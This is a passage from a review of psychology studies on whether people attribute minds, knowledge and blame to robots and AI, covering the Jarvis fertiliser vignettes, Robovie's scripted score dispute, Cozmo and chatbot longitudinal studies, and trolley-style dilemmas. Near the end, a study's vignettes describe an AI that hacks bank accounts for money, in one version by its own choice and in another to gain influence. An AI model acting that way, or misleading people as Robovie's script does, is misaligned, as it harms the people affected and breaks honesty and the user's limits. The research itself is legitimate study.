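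Earlier findings are mixed. Stuart and Kneer describe a study in which Jaime Banks asked people directly whether a robot had a mind, and about 60 percent said no. In another study, Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle found that people explained the behaviour of both robots and humans by citing beliefs and desires, but mentioned wants and needs less often for robots. People may therefore be more likely to say "the robot thought I would go left" than "the robot wanted to win."

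Stuart and Kneer tested whether people attribute a guilty state of mind to robots, and whether they mean it. They recruited 614 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the 513 who passed an attention check and spent at least 15 seconds on the main task. Each read a short story in which "Jarvis" manages the potato fields of a farming company, Shill & Co. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser that increases the harvest but pollutes the groundwater.

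The story had twelve versions. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company called Jarvis Ltd., or a robot with artificial intelligence "which can make its own decisions". Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions the season was dry and many local people fell seriously ill, while in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and how strongly they agreed that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater and that he wanted to.

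Participants judged the action about equally wrong whether a human, a company or a robot had done it. Whether the agent knew of the danger made far more difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect size for knowledge was 0.19 for wrongness and 0.22 for blame, while the effect size for type of agent was almost zero for wrongness and 0.04 for blame. They blamed the company about as much as the human, and the robot somewhat less than either, except when the robot did not know of the danger and nobody came to harm.

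Participants also rated the agents' mental states similarly. Whichever kind of agent Jarvis was, they agreed that he knew he would pollute the water when told that he did, and disagreed when told that he did not. They were more inclined to say that he wanted to pollute the water if he knew that he would, but even then the average rating was below the middle of the scale for all three agents. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people blame robots much as they blame humans because they attribute much the same mental states to both.

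The knowledge ratings cannot support much of that conclusion, because participants who agreed that the robot knew about the pollution were repeating what the story had just told them. Stuart and Kneer treat the difference as a sign that participants had taken in the story. The story also said that the robot could make its own decisions, so the study does not show that people would credit a robot with decisions unprompted. It does show that very few participants can have found the idea of a knowing robot too absurd to accept, and that once they accepted it, they used it in judging blame as they would for a person.

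### Why a worse outcome lowered the robot's blame

In Stuart and Kneer's experiment, participants blamed a robot less when its action made people ill than when the weather happened to prevent harm from the same action. People usually blame one another more when harm results, and participants blamed the human and the company more for the bad outcome when they had not known of the danger. Stuart and Kneer call this reversal for robots the inverse outcome effect. It also appeared in the ratings of knowledge. When an agent knew about the pollution and caused harm, participants were less willing to agree that it knew if it was a robot than if it was a human, but they rated the two alike when no harm followed.

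The difference in blame between the harmful and the lucky robot was small. It was barely significant when the robot knew of the danger (p = 0.047) and not significant when the robot did not know (p = 0.078). The difference between the robot and the other two agents in the harmful cases was clearer (p < 0.007 in every comparison).

Stuart and Kneer prefer the explanation that people faced with a real injury look for a human who can answer for it, and therefore play down the robot's guilt. A preprint of their paper offers two others. People may blame to teach, and after serious harm they may want to teach the humans behind the machine. Or they may want to make an example of someone, and unplugging one robot does not warn the others. Stuart and Kneer point out that this last idea cannot easily explain why people blamed the lucky robot as much as they did. Participants rated only Jarvis, so the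 experiment cannot show whether they shifted the blame to the farming company.

If the preferred explanation is right, it bears on how seriously people mean their blame. Participants blamed the robot more freely when nobody had suffered and nothing depended on the answer, and held back when the story contained sick people. We would expect this if blaming the robot were partly a way of going along with the story. But it would also fit people who sincerely think that the robot is at fault and that someone else is more so.

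### With and without quotation marks

To find out whether participants meant "knew" literally, Stuart and Kneer showed them the story again and asked how far they agreed with four statements on one screen: Jarvis knew that he would pollute the groundwater, "knew" it in quotation marks, had information that he would, or was aware that he would. If participants had been speaking loosely about the robot, they should have switched to "knew" in quotation marks or to "had information". They did not do so detectably more for the robot than for the human or the company.

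Stuart and Kneer had proposed that people slide from the intentional stance into treating a robot as a moral agent. On a moderate version of this idea, people do this automatically but change their minds on reflection. On a strong version, they come to mean what they say. Stuart and Kneer read the result as support for the strong version. In the preprint, they also use it to argue against the philosopher Susanne Schmetkamp's view that we understand robots as we understand fictional characters.

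The test is too weak for either purpose. Participants did not have to choose between the statements, and someone who knows a thing also has information about it, so they could agree with the cautious wording and still hold that the robot knows. Nor would make-believe lead people to prefer quotation marks. A theatre audience asked whether Hamlet knew that his uncle was a murderer will say that he knew, without quotation marks, because in the play he did. Jarvis is also a character in a story. To separate belief from make-believe, researchers would need to ask participants whether a robot they had met really knew anything or whether that was only a way of talking.

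### One robot and robots in general

In an earlier experiment, in 2008, the psychologist Susan Fussell and colleagues did compare what people say about one robot with what they think of robots in general, though their participants did not meet a robot either. Participants saw a photograph of an interviewer, either a robot or a human, and transcripts of health interviews in which the interviewer was polite in half of the cases and impolite in the rest. They summarised the interviews in their own words and marked adjectives as true or false of the interviewer. Later they answered a survey about whether a robot interviewer would have moods, attitudes and feelings.

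Participants described the particular robot in strongly human terms, in both their summaries and their choice of adjectives. In the survey, however, they attributed very few human qualities to robots in general. Darling could say that the descriptions reveal a belief that participants suppressed when they stopped to think. Someone who favours make-believe could say that participants stopped pretending when they reached the survey, as the woman in the film did when she began to laugh.

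A third, simpler explanation is that "polite" can describe a way of talking, and a robot that says "please" talks politely whether or not it has any attitude towards the patient. A person can therefore mark "polite" as true of a robot and deny that robots have attitudes without contradicting herself. But this does not explain why the general answers also changed. People who had read about the robot interviewer attributed more human qualities to robots in the survey than people who had read about the human interviewer. If the earlier descriptions had been only a manner of speaking, or a game that ended with the task, they should not have changed people's considered views. Fussell and colleagues expected people to think of robots in general as more human as they dealt with more of them.

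### What each state implies for blame

Suppose the robot in the museum wins by placing two marks in one turn, and the visitor says it cheated. If she literally believes that it chose to break the rules, she is making a real accusation, which facts can show to be wrong. An attendant might explain that a faulty sensor had missed the first mark. If she accepted that explanation and still blamed the robot, she would need to give a different reason.

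An unconscious belief would make her blame harder to correct. She might tell the attendant that of course a machine cannot cheat, and still resent it enough to give it a low score on the feedback screen. The man who is curt with his mother-in-law treats her unfairly if she does not resent him, and he cannot correct this until he notices his belief that she does. The robot may not be treated unfairly, but the people who maintain it could be, if the low score counts against them.

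The intentional stance is justified by the predictions it gets right, such as "It wants to win, so it will take the centre square." That success doesn't support an accusation such as "It should be ashamed of itself", which predicts nothing. Dennett holds that a robot whose behaviour can be reliably predicted in this way really does want to win, but wanting to win is not an offence. A visitor who accuses the robot of breaking a rule would still have to show that it understood the rule and could have followed it, which are the ordinary conditions of knowledge and control.

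Make-believe can produce real anger, but anger at a fictional character is not evidence that a real person did wrong. When Hamlet stabs Polonius, the audience is horrified, but nobody thinks the actor has committed murder. Sweeney (2021), in *A fictional dualism model of social robots*, makes a similar distinction about a robot's moral claims on us. She thinks people lay a fiction over the machine, and in her book *Social Robots* (2023) she describes this fiction as having "wants, needs and desires". She holds that our emotional reactions to the fiction are not direct evidence that the robot deserves moral consideration. By the same reasoning, they are not direct evidence that the robot deserves blame.

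The accusation may still point to a real wrong, because a robot can do real things while people pretend. Clark and Fischer compare robots to employees who act for someone else. If a server at a bakery cheats a customer, the customer blames the server but holds the bakery legally responsible. They suggest that a student whose robot tutor makes mistakes may similarly blame the tutor while holding the school or the manufacturer responsible. The comparison works for the bakery, but it fails for the server because she can be guilty of cheating in her own right, whereas the tutor whom the student blames is a character. If the museum had promised a prize and the robot's double move had made the visitor lose the game, she would have a real complaint against the museum.

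## Whether the attribution lasts

The people who played with Robovie spent fifteen minutes with it, and the people who blamed Jarvis for polluting the groundwater never met a robot. Judgements formed this quickly may not last. People's first reaction to a new technology can differ from their long-term reaction, which is called a novelty effect. A robot that seems to have a will of its own on the first day may seem like an ordinary appliance by the end of the month. An attribution could also survive months of use and then disappear once someone explained how the robot worked, though the evidence about explanations is weaker than the evidence about time.

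### A peak, a decline and a stable level

In *The Dynamics of Anthropomorphism in Robotics*, Lemaignan, Fink and Dillenbourg (2014) proposed a model of how anthropomorphism changes as someone gets used to a robot. It rises to a peak in the first phase, which lasts between a few seconds and a couple of hours. Over the next several days it declines, because the person learns to predict the robot's behaviour and increasingly treats it as a tool. It then settles at a level that may be zero or well above zero. The owner of a new robot vacuum, for example, might at first think that it is exploring the flat. After a week she knows that it turns whenever it bumps into something, and the impression of curiosity fades. If people see minds in machines partly in order to predict them, as proposed in the three-factor theory, they have less need to do so once they can predict the machines in other ways.

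Surprising behaviour can reverse the decline in attributed agency for a while. If a delivery robot that always uses the same corridor takes another one day, people who can't see why may conclude that it weighed up the two routes. They will attribute less agency to it if they think it has broken down. Either conclusion can be wrong, since people may mistake a sensor fault for a decision or a planned detour for a fault.

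This part of the model matters for blame because people usually blame a machine when something has gone wrong, often unexpectedly. An owner who has regarded her robot vacuum as a tool for months may still see it as making a decision when it pulls a lamp off a table. Her everyday attitude would then be a poor guide to how she judges it after an accident.

In a longer paper, *The Cognitive Correlates of Anthropomorphism*, the same researchers and a fourth colleague add that people who know more about technology tend to settle at a lower level, and that a person's initial level generally does not predict their final one. A humanlike robot may disappoint its owner and end up unused, and people can become lastingly attached to a plain one. Some soldiers named their PackBots, military robots with no humanlike features, and asked for a damaged one to be repaired rather than replaced.

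Lemaignan and colleagues call the model preliminary and their account of the thinking behind it speculative. The model allows almost any final level of anthropomorphism, so evidence could most easily refute its predictions of an early peak and a decline. It also describes outward signs of anthropomorphism, so a stable level might reflect sincere belief, make-believe or a habit of speech.

### Eight weeks with a toy robot

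Kühne, Peter and colleagues (2024) followed 342 Dutch children aged 8 or 9 who received a Cozmo robot at home. Cozmo looks like a small bulldozer, shows facial expressions on a screen and makes speech-like sounds. The children rated four statements from 1 to 5: that Cozmo does what it itself wants to do, can be happy and angry, knows that it is a robot, and can think for itself. They first rated these after watching a 26-second video. About a month later they played with their own Cozmo for half an hour and rated the statements again, then did so four more times at intervals of about two weeks.

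The average rose after the first play session, stayed level for two weeks and then declined. A statistical analysis sorted the children into two groups that changed differently. The group figures below follow from Kühne and colleagues' estimates of each group's starting level and later changes.

| Time of questionnaire | All 342 children | Larger group (266) | Smaller group (76) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
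| After the video only | 2.88 | 3.10 | 2.14 |
| After the first play session | 3.42 | 3.63 | 2.71 |
| 2 weeks later | 3.43 | 3.66 | 2.61 |
| 4 weeks later | 3.28 | 3.57 | 2.25 |
| 6 weeks later | 3.24 | 3.57 | 2.12 |
| 8 weeks later | 3.22 | 3.55 | 2.10 |

The first play session raised the average by 0.54 points. Eight weeks later it was still 0.34 points above the starting level, so about 63 percent of the rise remained. The analysis sorted the children into two groups. The larger group kept about 84 percent of its rise and the smaller group lost all of it, so the overall figure describes neither group well. The groups are also a simplification, because the analysis assumes that all the children in a group follow the same path. Kühne and colleagues chose two groups because adding a third hardly improved the fit and adding a fourth left one group with only 16 children.

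These results support the general shape of Lemaignan and colleagues' model. The average peaked early, and most of the later decline came in a single two-week interval, after which the average nearly levelled off. The timing fits less well, since the model predicts a decline within days and these children still showed none at two weeks. The group that began almost a point higher, before any of the children had touched the robot, also ended higher, so the initial level gave some indication of the final one.

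Children who had often seen real robots on television, online or in print were more likely to be in the larger group. Each extra point on a five-point scale of exposure multiplied the odds by 1.72. Watching a film of a robot doing a person's job teaches a child little about how the robot works, so this finding need not contradict the idea that people who know technology anthropomorphise less. Neither trouble with other children nor discomfort at not understanding things predicted which group a child was in, although Kühne and colleagues had expected both to.

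The peak comes from the study's least reliable measurements. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how closely people's answers to related questions go together, has a maximum of 1. It was 0.57 after the first play session and 0.56 two weeks later, compared with 0.68 beforehand and 0.72 to 0.76 later on. Kühne and colleagues suggest that the children were still making up their minds about what Cozmo was. Low reliability makes an average harder to interpret, though it does not in itself raise or lower it. A child who thought that Cozmo could be angry but could not think for itself might get the same score as a child who thought the opposite. Only the statements about wanting and thinking are clearly about agency, so the combined score does not show that perceived agency in particular lasted.

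The study is also weak evidence about adults. Children of 8 and 9 can reason about what others believe, but their understanding of minds is still developing, and they may be slower than adults to give up a first impression of a robot. Even the evidence about children is limited. They owned Cozmo for eight weeks but may have played with it much less than that, because nobody prompted them to use it after the first session.

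### Changes that an average can hide

Van den Berghe, de Haas and colleagues (2021), in *A toy or a friend?*, studied 104 Dutch five-year-olds who had seven English lessons with a NAO robot over three weeks. The children answered twelve questions about the robot before and after the lessons. On average, they attributed humanlike qualities to it in 60 percent of their answers before the lessons and 57 percent afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, only 45 children gave about the same number of such answers both times, while 35 gave fewer and 24 gave more.

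After the lessons, fewer children also thought the robot could be sad (down from 66 to 41 percent) or feel pain (down from 46 to 29 percent). More thought it could recognise them (up from 49 to 89 percent), and somewhat more thought it understood what they said. The lessons may explain these changes, since the robot had responded to each child many times and had presumably given little sign of pain. There was no general shift from feeling to thinking, however, as fewer children thought afterwards that the robot could think, and 92 percent said both times that it could enjoy something.

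Before the first questionnaire, the children had already danced with the robot and shaken its hand in a group session. If attribution peaked early, van den Berghe and colleagues may therefore have started measuring near the peak. The small decline would then be more comparable with Cozmo's first two weeks than with the rise before them.

For *Social Reading*, Michaelis and Mutlu (2018) gave twelve children a robot called Minnie to read with at home for two weeks. Kühne and colleagues, who summarise the interviews, report that the number of children who attributed emotions and a personality to Minnie rose from two to nine, while the number who described it as aware or alive fell from twelve to eight. Mutlu told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that the biggest shock was that "two weeks later, the kids are still relating to the character". His phrase fits the view that children respond to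 a robot as they would to a character in a story, who can have a rich personality without being alive. With twelve children, though, a few changed answers could produce much of this pattern.

Adults' impressions also settle at different speeds. In *The persistence of first impressions* (2021), Paetzel and colleagues had 49 people play a geography game with a robot in three sessions, three to ten days apart. Participants' view of the robot's competence settled fastest, and their sense of threat fluctuated most. More and less humanlike robots continued to make different impressions across the sessions, which suggests that the effects of appearance are not due only to novelty. But judging a robot competent is different from attributing agency to it, just as a person can think a pocket calculator highly competent without supposing that it chooses its answers.

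### Three weeks with a chatbot

People might go on attributing agency to a chatbot that converses fluently for longer than to a toy with a few set games. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. On days 7, 14 and 21, the 155 who finished rated their chatbot or game on 22 questions, including whether it could plan, exercise self-control, feel pain, and act morally or immorally.

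People anthropomorphised the chatbot more at all three points if they had said on the first day that they wanted company or someone to talk to. The correlations were 0.34, 0.45 and 0.38, so this difference had not faded by the third week. Loneliness did not predict anthropomorphism, nor did the wish for company among those who played word games.

The trial cannot show whether a typical user's impression of the chatbot faded. Guingrich and Graziano took no rating before or just after the first conversation, so an early peak could already have passed by day 7. Their analysis of change over time covers loneliness, social health and the wish for company, but not anthropomorphism. Some participants attributed mental states to the word games, perhaps because they thought of the game as an opponent. People may therefore agree with some of the anthropomorphism statements about things that don't seem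 much like a person.

Four weeks after the trial, only 14 of the 65 chatbot users who replied said they had continued to use it afterwards, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players. But people can lose interest in a machine, as they do in other people, and still see it as an agent. In a nine-week school trial of a humanoid robot, led by the roboticist Takayuki Kanda, children played with the robot less and less, yet in the eighth week they were making an information board about its character.

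### Four years with a reading robot

Luka is a small robot that reads picture books aloud and has expressive eyes on a screen. In 2021, twenty Toronto-area families who had recently bought one for a child aged 3 to 6 took part in a study. Zhao and McEwen interviewed 19 of these families four years later for *The robot that stayed* (2025). They found that 18 still had the robot, though the children had outgrown the books and most families seldom used it.

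Ten of the children said that Luka had feelings or got lonely if nobody turned it on, usually with a sheepish laugh, as if they knew they were pretending. Lucas, aged 9, compared Luka to a little brother and added, "I know he's a robot, but I would feel sad if he was gone." When Luka's battery ran out, another boy, Ethan, cried that the family had killed it, and he was relieved when it started up again.

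These families had chosen to buy the robot, and the interviewers asked them directly about attachment, so other owners might well show less of it. Still, the interviews show that people can keep talking about a robot as if it had feelings for years after they understand that it is a machine. They do not show that the children believed Luka had feelings, and even the families' reluctance to throw it away need not reflect such a belief. One parent said they did not think it was alive, but that discarding it felt wrong, "like throwing away a gift". Zhao and McEwen recorded affection and worry, not accusations, and someone who keeps a robot charged out of kindness might never think of holding it responsible for anything.

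### When people learn how the machine works

Lucas knew that Luka was a robot, but that knowledge is too general to settle whether a robot chose to do something. That requires knowing what produced the behaviour, which people do not necessarily learn by getting used to a robot. A child may learn to predict exactly when Cozmo will look angry without knowing that a programmer selected the expression. Kühne and colleagues explained how robots work, and how they differ from people, only at the end of their study. Another questionnaire after that explanation would have shown whether the explanation removed what remained of the rise.

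The communication researcher Caroline van Straten and her colleagues told children that a robot lacked psychological abilities such as self-consciousness. According to van den Berghe and colleagues, these children anthropomorphised and trusted the robot less, which suggests that explanation can weaken the attribution. But *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on children and voice assistants, quotes a more cautious conclusion that van Straten and colleagues drew from work with 144 children aged 8 and 9. They concluded that even children who understand that a robot lacks humanlike psychological abilities, and who hear repeatedly that it is a technology, may not see it as more like a technology than a human being.

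The review suggests that the children, who are growing up with machines that talk, may be forming their own ideas of what distinguishes people from machines rather than being confused. This is a good reason not to treat every unusual answer as a mistake. But a child with a new concept of a machine can still be wrong about whether a particular robot decided anything.

Two experiments tested whether explanations change blame. In the first, Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) asked 410 people online to decide which mushrooms in 15 photographs they would pick, with advice from an AI app. About half saw only the app's verdict. The others also saw which parts of the photograph had mattered most to the verdict, and example images for comparison. Everyone then imagined giving a friend a mushroom that the app had recommended but that turned out to be poisonous. Those who had seen explanations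 blamed the AI less, averaging 3.72 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 4.15 for the others. They did not blame themselves significantly more.

The second experiment did not reproduce this effect. Leichtmann and colleagues showed 501 people either no explanation or one of three kinds. The average blame of the AI was 4.72 without an explanation and between 4.53 and 4.62 with one, and none of these differences was significant. The first experiment had combined two kinds of explanation, which might have had more effect than either alone, but its result may also have been due to chance. The evidence that explaining an AI's output reduces blame is therefore weak.

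Neither experiment is a very direct test of whether people still attribute agency to a system once they know how it works. A highlighted patch on a mushroom's cap shows what influenced the app's verdict, but not whether the app made a choice. A person could even take the patch to be the app's reason, just as an expert might point to the same patch to explain a judgement.

Participants in the second experiment also blamed the app, though they didn't think it had much of a mind. On scales from 1 to 5, they rated it an average of 1.80 for free will and 1.99 for having a mind of its own, yet their blame averaged 4.63 out of 7. Blame was not significantly correlated with either rating. Some participants explained that everyone who had contributed to the poisoning was partly to blame, which sounds more like a claim about causes than an accusation. If many people meant this, teaching them that the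 app has no mind would not change their answers, because they never thought it had one.

### Blame after repeated contact

None of these studies asked the same people at different times how much they blamed a robot. Leichtmann and colleagues measured blame once, after an imagined accident with an app. The studies that followed people over weeks or years measured other things, such as anthropomorphism, perceived competence or attachment. We therefore can't infer from the Cozmo figures that blame also peaks early and then declines.

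Researchers could test this by having a robot knock over some children's block towers in the first week and other children's in the eighth. They would need separate groups because a child might be less surprised the second time. If children come to see the robot as a tool, those in the eighth week should blame it less. But the five-year-olds in van den Berghe and colleagues' study became more convinced that their robot recognised them and understood what they said. In Stuart and Kneer's experiment, what the robot knew affected blame far more than whether the agent was a robot or a human. A child who has come to think that the robot understands "don't touch my tower" may therefore blame it more in the eighth week than in the first.

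## How much people blame robots, and for what

People blame robots, though usually less than they would blame a human for the same thing. Most of the evidence comes from written stories about imaginary robots. The main exception is the game with Robovie, where the people who judged the robot had just lost $20 because of its mistake.

### Robovie, a human and a vending machine

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, tested 40 undergraduates one at a time. Each student played a game at the end of a 15-minute meeting that made the robot, Robovie, seem friendly and competent. Robovie shook the student's hand, talked about bonsai trees and asked the student to move a ball out of its way. It also contradicted the experimenter about where the trees came from. The experimenter insisted at first but then gave in and apologised, so each student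 had seen the robot win an argument about a fact before it announced the wrong score in the game. Ackerman reports that 92 percent of the students talked to Robovie in ways that went beyond ordinary politeness, with one telling it about having a cold.

When students objected to the score, the robot, Robovie, followed the script in Kahn and colleagues' coding manual and told them that they must be mistaken and had seemed nervous during the game. A second experimenter stepped in once the argument had ended, become repetitive or made the student raise their voice in anger. The first experimenter then interviewed each student for 50 minutes about Robovie, a human who made the same mistake, and a vending machine that failed to give change. On average, the students held Robovie less accountable than the human but more so than the vending machine.

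The figure of 65 percent who held Robovie accountable to some degree is rough, because with a sample of 40, the true share among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 78 percent. It also includes students who held the robot only slightly accountable. The comparison with the vending machine is more informative, because some people will assign a little responsibility to anything that causes a loss. One student began to say that the vending machine might be responsible, then stopped: "But then again wait. No it's a machine".

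Even in this comparison, the cases were not closely matched. The vending machine kept some change, whereas Robovie refused to give students a $20 prize and argued with them about it. The students had just met Robovie but had to imagine the human and the vending machine. Robovie had also told students who kept arguing that it was responsible for the decision, and some may have believed it.

The students' reasons varied. One put the robot's responsibility at six or seven out of seven because "he holds in his hands my twenty dollars". Another would not call it entirely accountable because the student had felt too unsure of how to talk to a robot to put up a defence. A third compared forgiving Robovie to forgiving a dog for bringing mud into the house, because it is just a dog. That is closer to excusing the robot than to forgiving it, since saying "it's just a robot" denies that it was ever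 properly at fault.

### Whether robots are a new kind of being

Kahn and colleagues interpret these results using their New Ontological Category Hypothesis. An ontological category is a basic kind of thing, such as a living being or an artefact. The hypothesis is that people are coming to see social robots as a new kind, somewhere between living beings and artefacts. The interviewers asked the students whether Robovie was a living being, a technology or something in between, and Ackerman reports that the students split evenly between "technology" and "in between". One student described the robot as more than a machine and more than a dog or a cat, because it could talk.

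The intermediate ratings for accountability are weak evidence for a new category. If half of the students had treated Robovie as a machine and the other half as a person, the average would also have fallen in the middle. "Something in between" was also one of only three answers the interviewers offered. A combination of judgements that people made only about robots would be better evidence.

In *Adults’ Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness* (2014), Heather Gary, who had worked on the Robovie experiment, describes four studies of people working with Robovie on a design. In the last study, 48 adults watched a seven-minute video and answered questions about fairness, including whether the robot's name should appear on an award. They said that Robovie could be in an unfair situation but could not experience unfairness. People already say similar things about companies and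 the dead. A court can be unfair to a company, and a biographer to a dead poet, although neither the company nor the poet feels anything. Participants may therefore have been applying an old idea to the robot.

Gary's other studies are more relevant to blame. In the first, 24 adults spent about half an hour with Robovie and then gave it some credit for its contribution. In the second, 80 adults watched a four-minute video of one of those sessions. Half read that the robot produced its own behaviour, and half that someone controlled it remotely. Those who thought the behaviour was the robot's own attributed more agency to it and gave it more credit. Statistically, the difference in perceived agency accounted for the whole effect on credit. A third study, with 240 adults, separately varied the source of the robot's speech, movement and gaze. The source of its speech made the difference to perceived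 agency.

If blame works like credit, the students who lost the $20 would have blamed Robovie less if they had known about the hidden operator. Gary did not test this, and people may give credit more freely than blame, because adding a robot's name to an award does little harm, while blaming a robot may mean excusing a person.

### Killing one person to save four

People may also blame robots and humans for different choices. Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* used a story in which a runaway train carries four miners towards a wall. A repairman, a repair robot or an artificial intelligence can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. Participants read that the agent did or did not switch the train, and saw drawings of a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary computer. They rated how much blame the agent deserved on a slider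 from none to the most possible.

In the first experiment, with 633 participants, those who read a neutrally worded story blamed the human much more for switching the train (47.9) than for leaving it alone (27.8). They also blamed the humanoid robot more for switching it. They blamed the mechanical robot slightly more for leaving the train alone (31.4) than for switching it (24.0), so it received much less blame than the human only for switching. Malle and Scheutz suggest that people picture a mechanical robot as more rational and less prone to guilt, and so find it less blameworthy for sacrificing one person to save several.

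The effect disappeared when the wording drew attention to the miner on the side track, and a second experiment with 941 participants did not reproduce it. In a third, with 423 participants, the agent could stop the train by dropping a heavy cart in front of it, again killing one miner. Participants who saw pictures blamed the human more for acting than for not acting (49.9 against 32.2) and the mechanical robot slightly more for not acting (38.7 against 33.6), but the difference between these patterns was not quite significant (p = 0.08). The claim about appearance depends on the difference between the two robots, which was not significant in the first experiment either (p = 0.11). It is therefore still uncertain whether a humanlike appearance changes what people blame a robot for.

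Malle and Scheutz also asked participants to explain their ratings. In the three experiments, 35.5, 32.5 and 23 percent explicitly rejected artificial agents as targets of blame. Only 12 to 17 percent rejected the question of whether the agent's decision was morally wrong, so some people were willing to judge the decision but not to blame the agent. In earlier studies, people who rejected robots as targets of blame had typically denied that a robot had moral capacities or had held its programmers responsible.

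### What the robot can understand

The same gap between wrongness and blame appeared when Kneer and Stuart varied how much a robot could understand. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, they returned to Jarvis, the robot that manages potato fields, and gave it three levels of sophistication. In every version, Jarvis is aware of a 20 percent chance that a new fertiliser will pollute the groundwater, and uses it anyway. The simplest version has concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but lacks "pollution" and "human health". The middle one has all four concepts, can converse, and forms and tests hypotheses about what people are thinking. The most advanced also has something like emotions, and learns what distress is, for example, by associating it with a low battery.

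The 347 participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and were much less inclined to agree that it knew it was putting people's health at risk. The effect size for sophistication, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.35 for knowledge and 0.13 for blame. But they judged the action about equally wrong whichever robot had performed it. They seem to have thought that the simplest robot should not have done it but understood too little to be blamed, like a toddler who feeds chocolate to a dog.

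Giving the most advanced robot its quasi-emotions did not detectably increase blame. Nor did the robot's blame depend detectably on whether anyone fell ill.

Kneer and Stuart conclude that people start to blame a machine when it has a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel. Their design cannot show this, because the middle robot differs from the simplest one in several ways at once. People might have blamed a robot just as much if it knew what pollution does to human health but could not work out what anyone was thinking. The story about the simplest robot is also hard to make sense of, because the robot is aware of a risk of pollution but has no concept of pollution. Some participants may have resolved this contradiction by deciding that the robot did not really know about the risk.

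### What the word "robot" adds

In these stories, participants learn that a machine faced a choice or knew of a risk, which bystanders would not know in most real accidents. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, point out that most injuries involving robots have happened in industry, and that investigators put them down to unsafe practices, human error or mechanical faults. They therefore wrote short accident reports that contained nothing about the machine's choices. In one, a worker is repairing a conveyor belt when a sharp metal rod goes through his shoulder. The only difference between versions was whether an "autonomous fabrication robot" or a "fabrication machine" was moving the rod.

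In the first study, 145 people each read eight such reports, half about robots and half about machines. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated the robots 0.27 points higher for agency and 0.29 points higher for blame. In the second study, with 143 people, the differences were 0.30 and 0.35. Participants saw almost no capacity for feeling in either robots or machines, so perceived experience cannot explain the extra blame. In the first study's statistical model, perceived agency accounted for about half of the effect on blame. Dawtry and Callan assumed that seeing agency leads to blame and did not test whether blaming leads people to see agency.

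These differences are small, but they are a good estimate of what the label adds by itself. The measure of blame is less satisfactory because it averaged responses to three statements, one of which was that the robot or machine "caused this accident to happen". A person could agree with that statement about a falling branch without blaming the branch. Some of the extra blame may therefore reflect a belief that autonomous robots cause accidents more independently than other machines do.

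The third study left that statement out. Its 282 participants read about an armed military robot that fired its machine gun during a raid in which a civilian girl was fatally wounded. One version of the robot had better sensors, recognised people and objects more reliably, and worked with less human oversight. Participants rated it higher for agency than the simpler version (4.24 against 3.15) and blamed it more (3.53 against 2.95). Even so, its average blame rating was below the midpoint of the scale. The commanding officer averaged about 5.0 for blame and the robot operator between 4.7 and 4.9, whichever robot they had used.

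### When harm makes a robot seem less of an agent

Harmful behaviour can itself change how much agency people see in a robot, which matters if perceived agency leads to blame. Swiderska and Küster (2020), in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, tested two opposing predictions. People might see more of a mind in a robot that attacks someone, because an attack seems to require a plan. Or they might see less, as they sometimes do when they dehumanise human offenders.

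In the first experiment, 125 people read about a care robot and an elderly man who trips. They attributed less agency and consciousness to the robot if it attacked him than if it failed to support him. In the second, 112 people saw a still image of the robot swinging a club, reaching out to help or doing nothing. Their ratings of its agency did not differ significantly, but they attributed less capacity for feeling to the attacker than to the helper (2.67 against 3.39 on a scale from 1 to 7). In the third, 129 people watched an animation in which a robot or a human either kicked the man in the back or ran to help him. The attackers scored lower than the helpers on agency, experience and consciousness, and the effect was about the same for robots and humans.

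Swiderska and Küster conclude that people dehumanise malevolent robots. But their agency scale included questions about whether the robot understood other people and knew right from wrong. Someone who sees a care robot kick an old man has good reason to doubt both, and can give it lower ratings without thinking it less able to plan. In the second and third experiments, participants rated the attack as more intentional than the help. They could therefore see an attack as deliberate and still think the attacker had less of a mind, but a single agency score doesn't show this difference.

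The experiments did not measure blame, so they cannot show whether participants would have excused the robot because of its lower ratings. Participants judged the behaviour in the animations about equally wrong whether a robot or a human was responsible for it. An attacker's apparent ignorance of right and wrong might reduce blame, as it does for small children. Its apparent intention might increase blame, and the two effects could cancel out.

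### Recent comparisons of humans and machines

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies in which a total of 628 participants judged both a human and a machine in the same story. The stories were about driving, medicine and military decisions, and in each the human and the machine acted independently of each other. Participants blamed an agent that broke a norm more than one that followed it, and the size of this difference did not depend on whether the agent was a human or a machine. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines to the same moral standards as humans when they see the machines as acting autonomously.

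Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, reached a different result with software that has no body. In their stories, an AI system hacks into bank accounts to take money. In the low-agency version, the user tells it to hack the accounts. In the medium-agency version, the user asks it only to make money, and it chooses to do so by hacking. In the high-agency version, it also chooses the goal of making money, in order to gain influence. About 160 people in Britain and the United States each read one version and rated both the AI and the user from 0 to 100.

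| Version | AI as cause | AI's blame | User as cause | User's blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low agency | 62 | 47 | 82 | 87 |
| Medium agency | 80 | 74 | 51 | 50 |
| High agency | 78 | 73 | 48 | 49 |

People blamed the AI much more when it chose the means, but no more when it also chose the goal. Having its own goal may add little blame once the AI has already decided to commit a crime. Kneer and Stuart found a similar pattern, in which blame rose sharply from the simplest robot to the middle one, with no detectable rise after that. Neither study supports the idea that people blame a machine more with every increase in its abilities.

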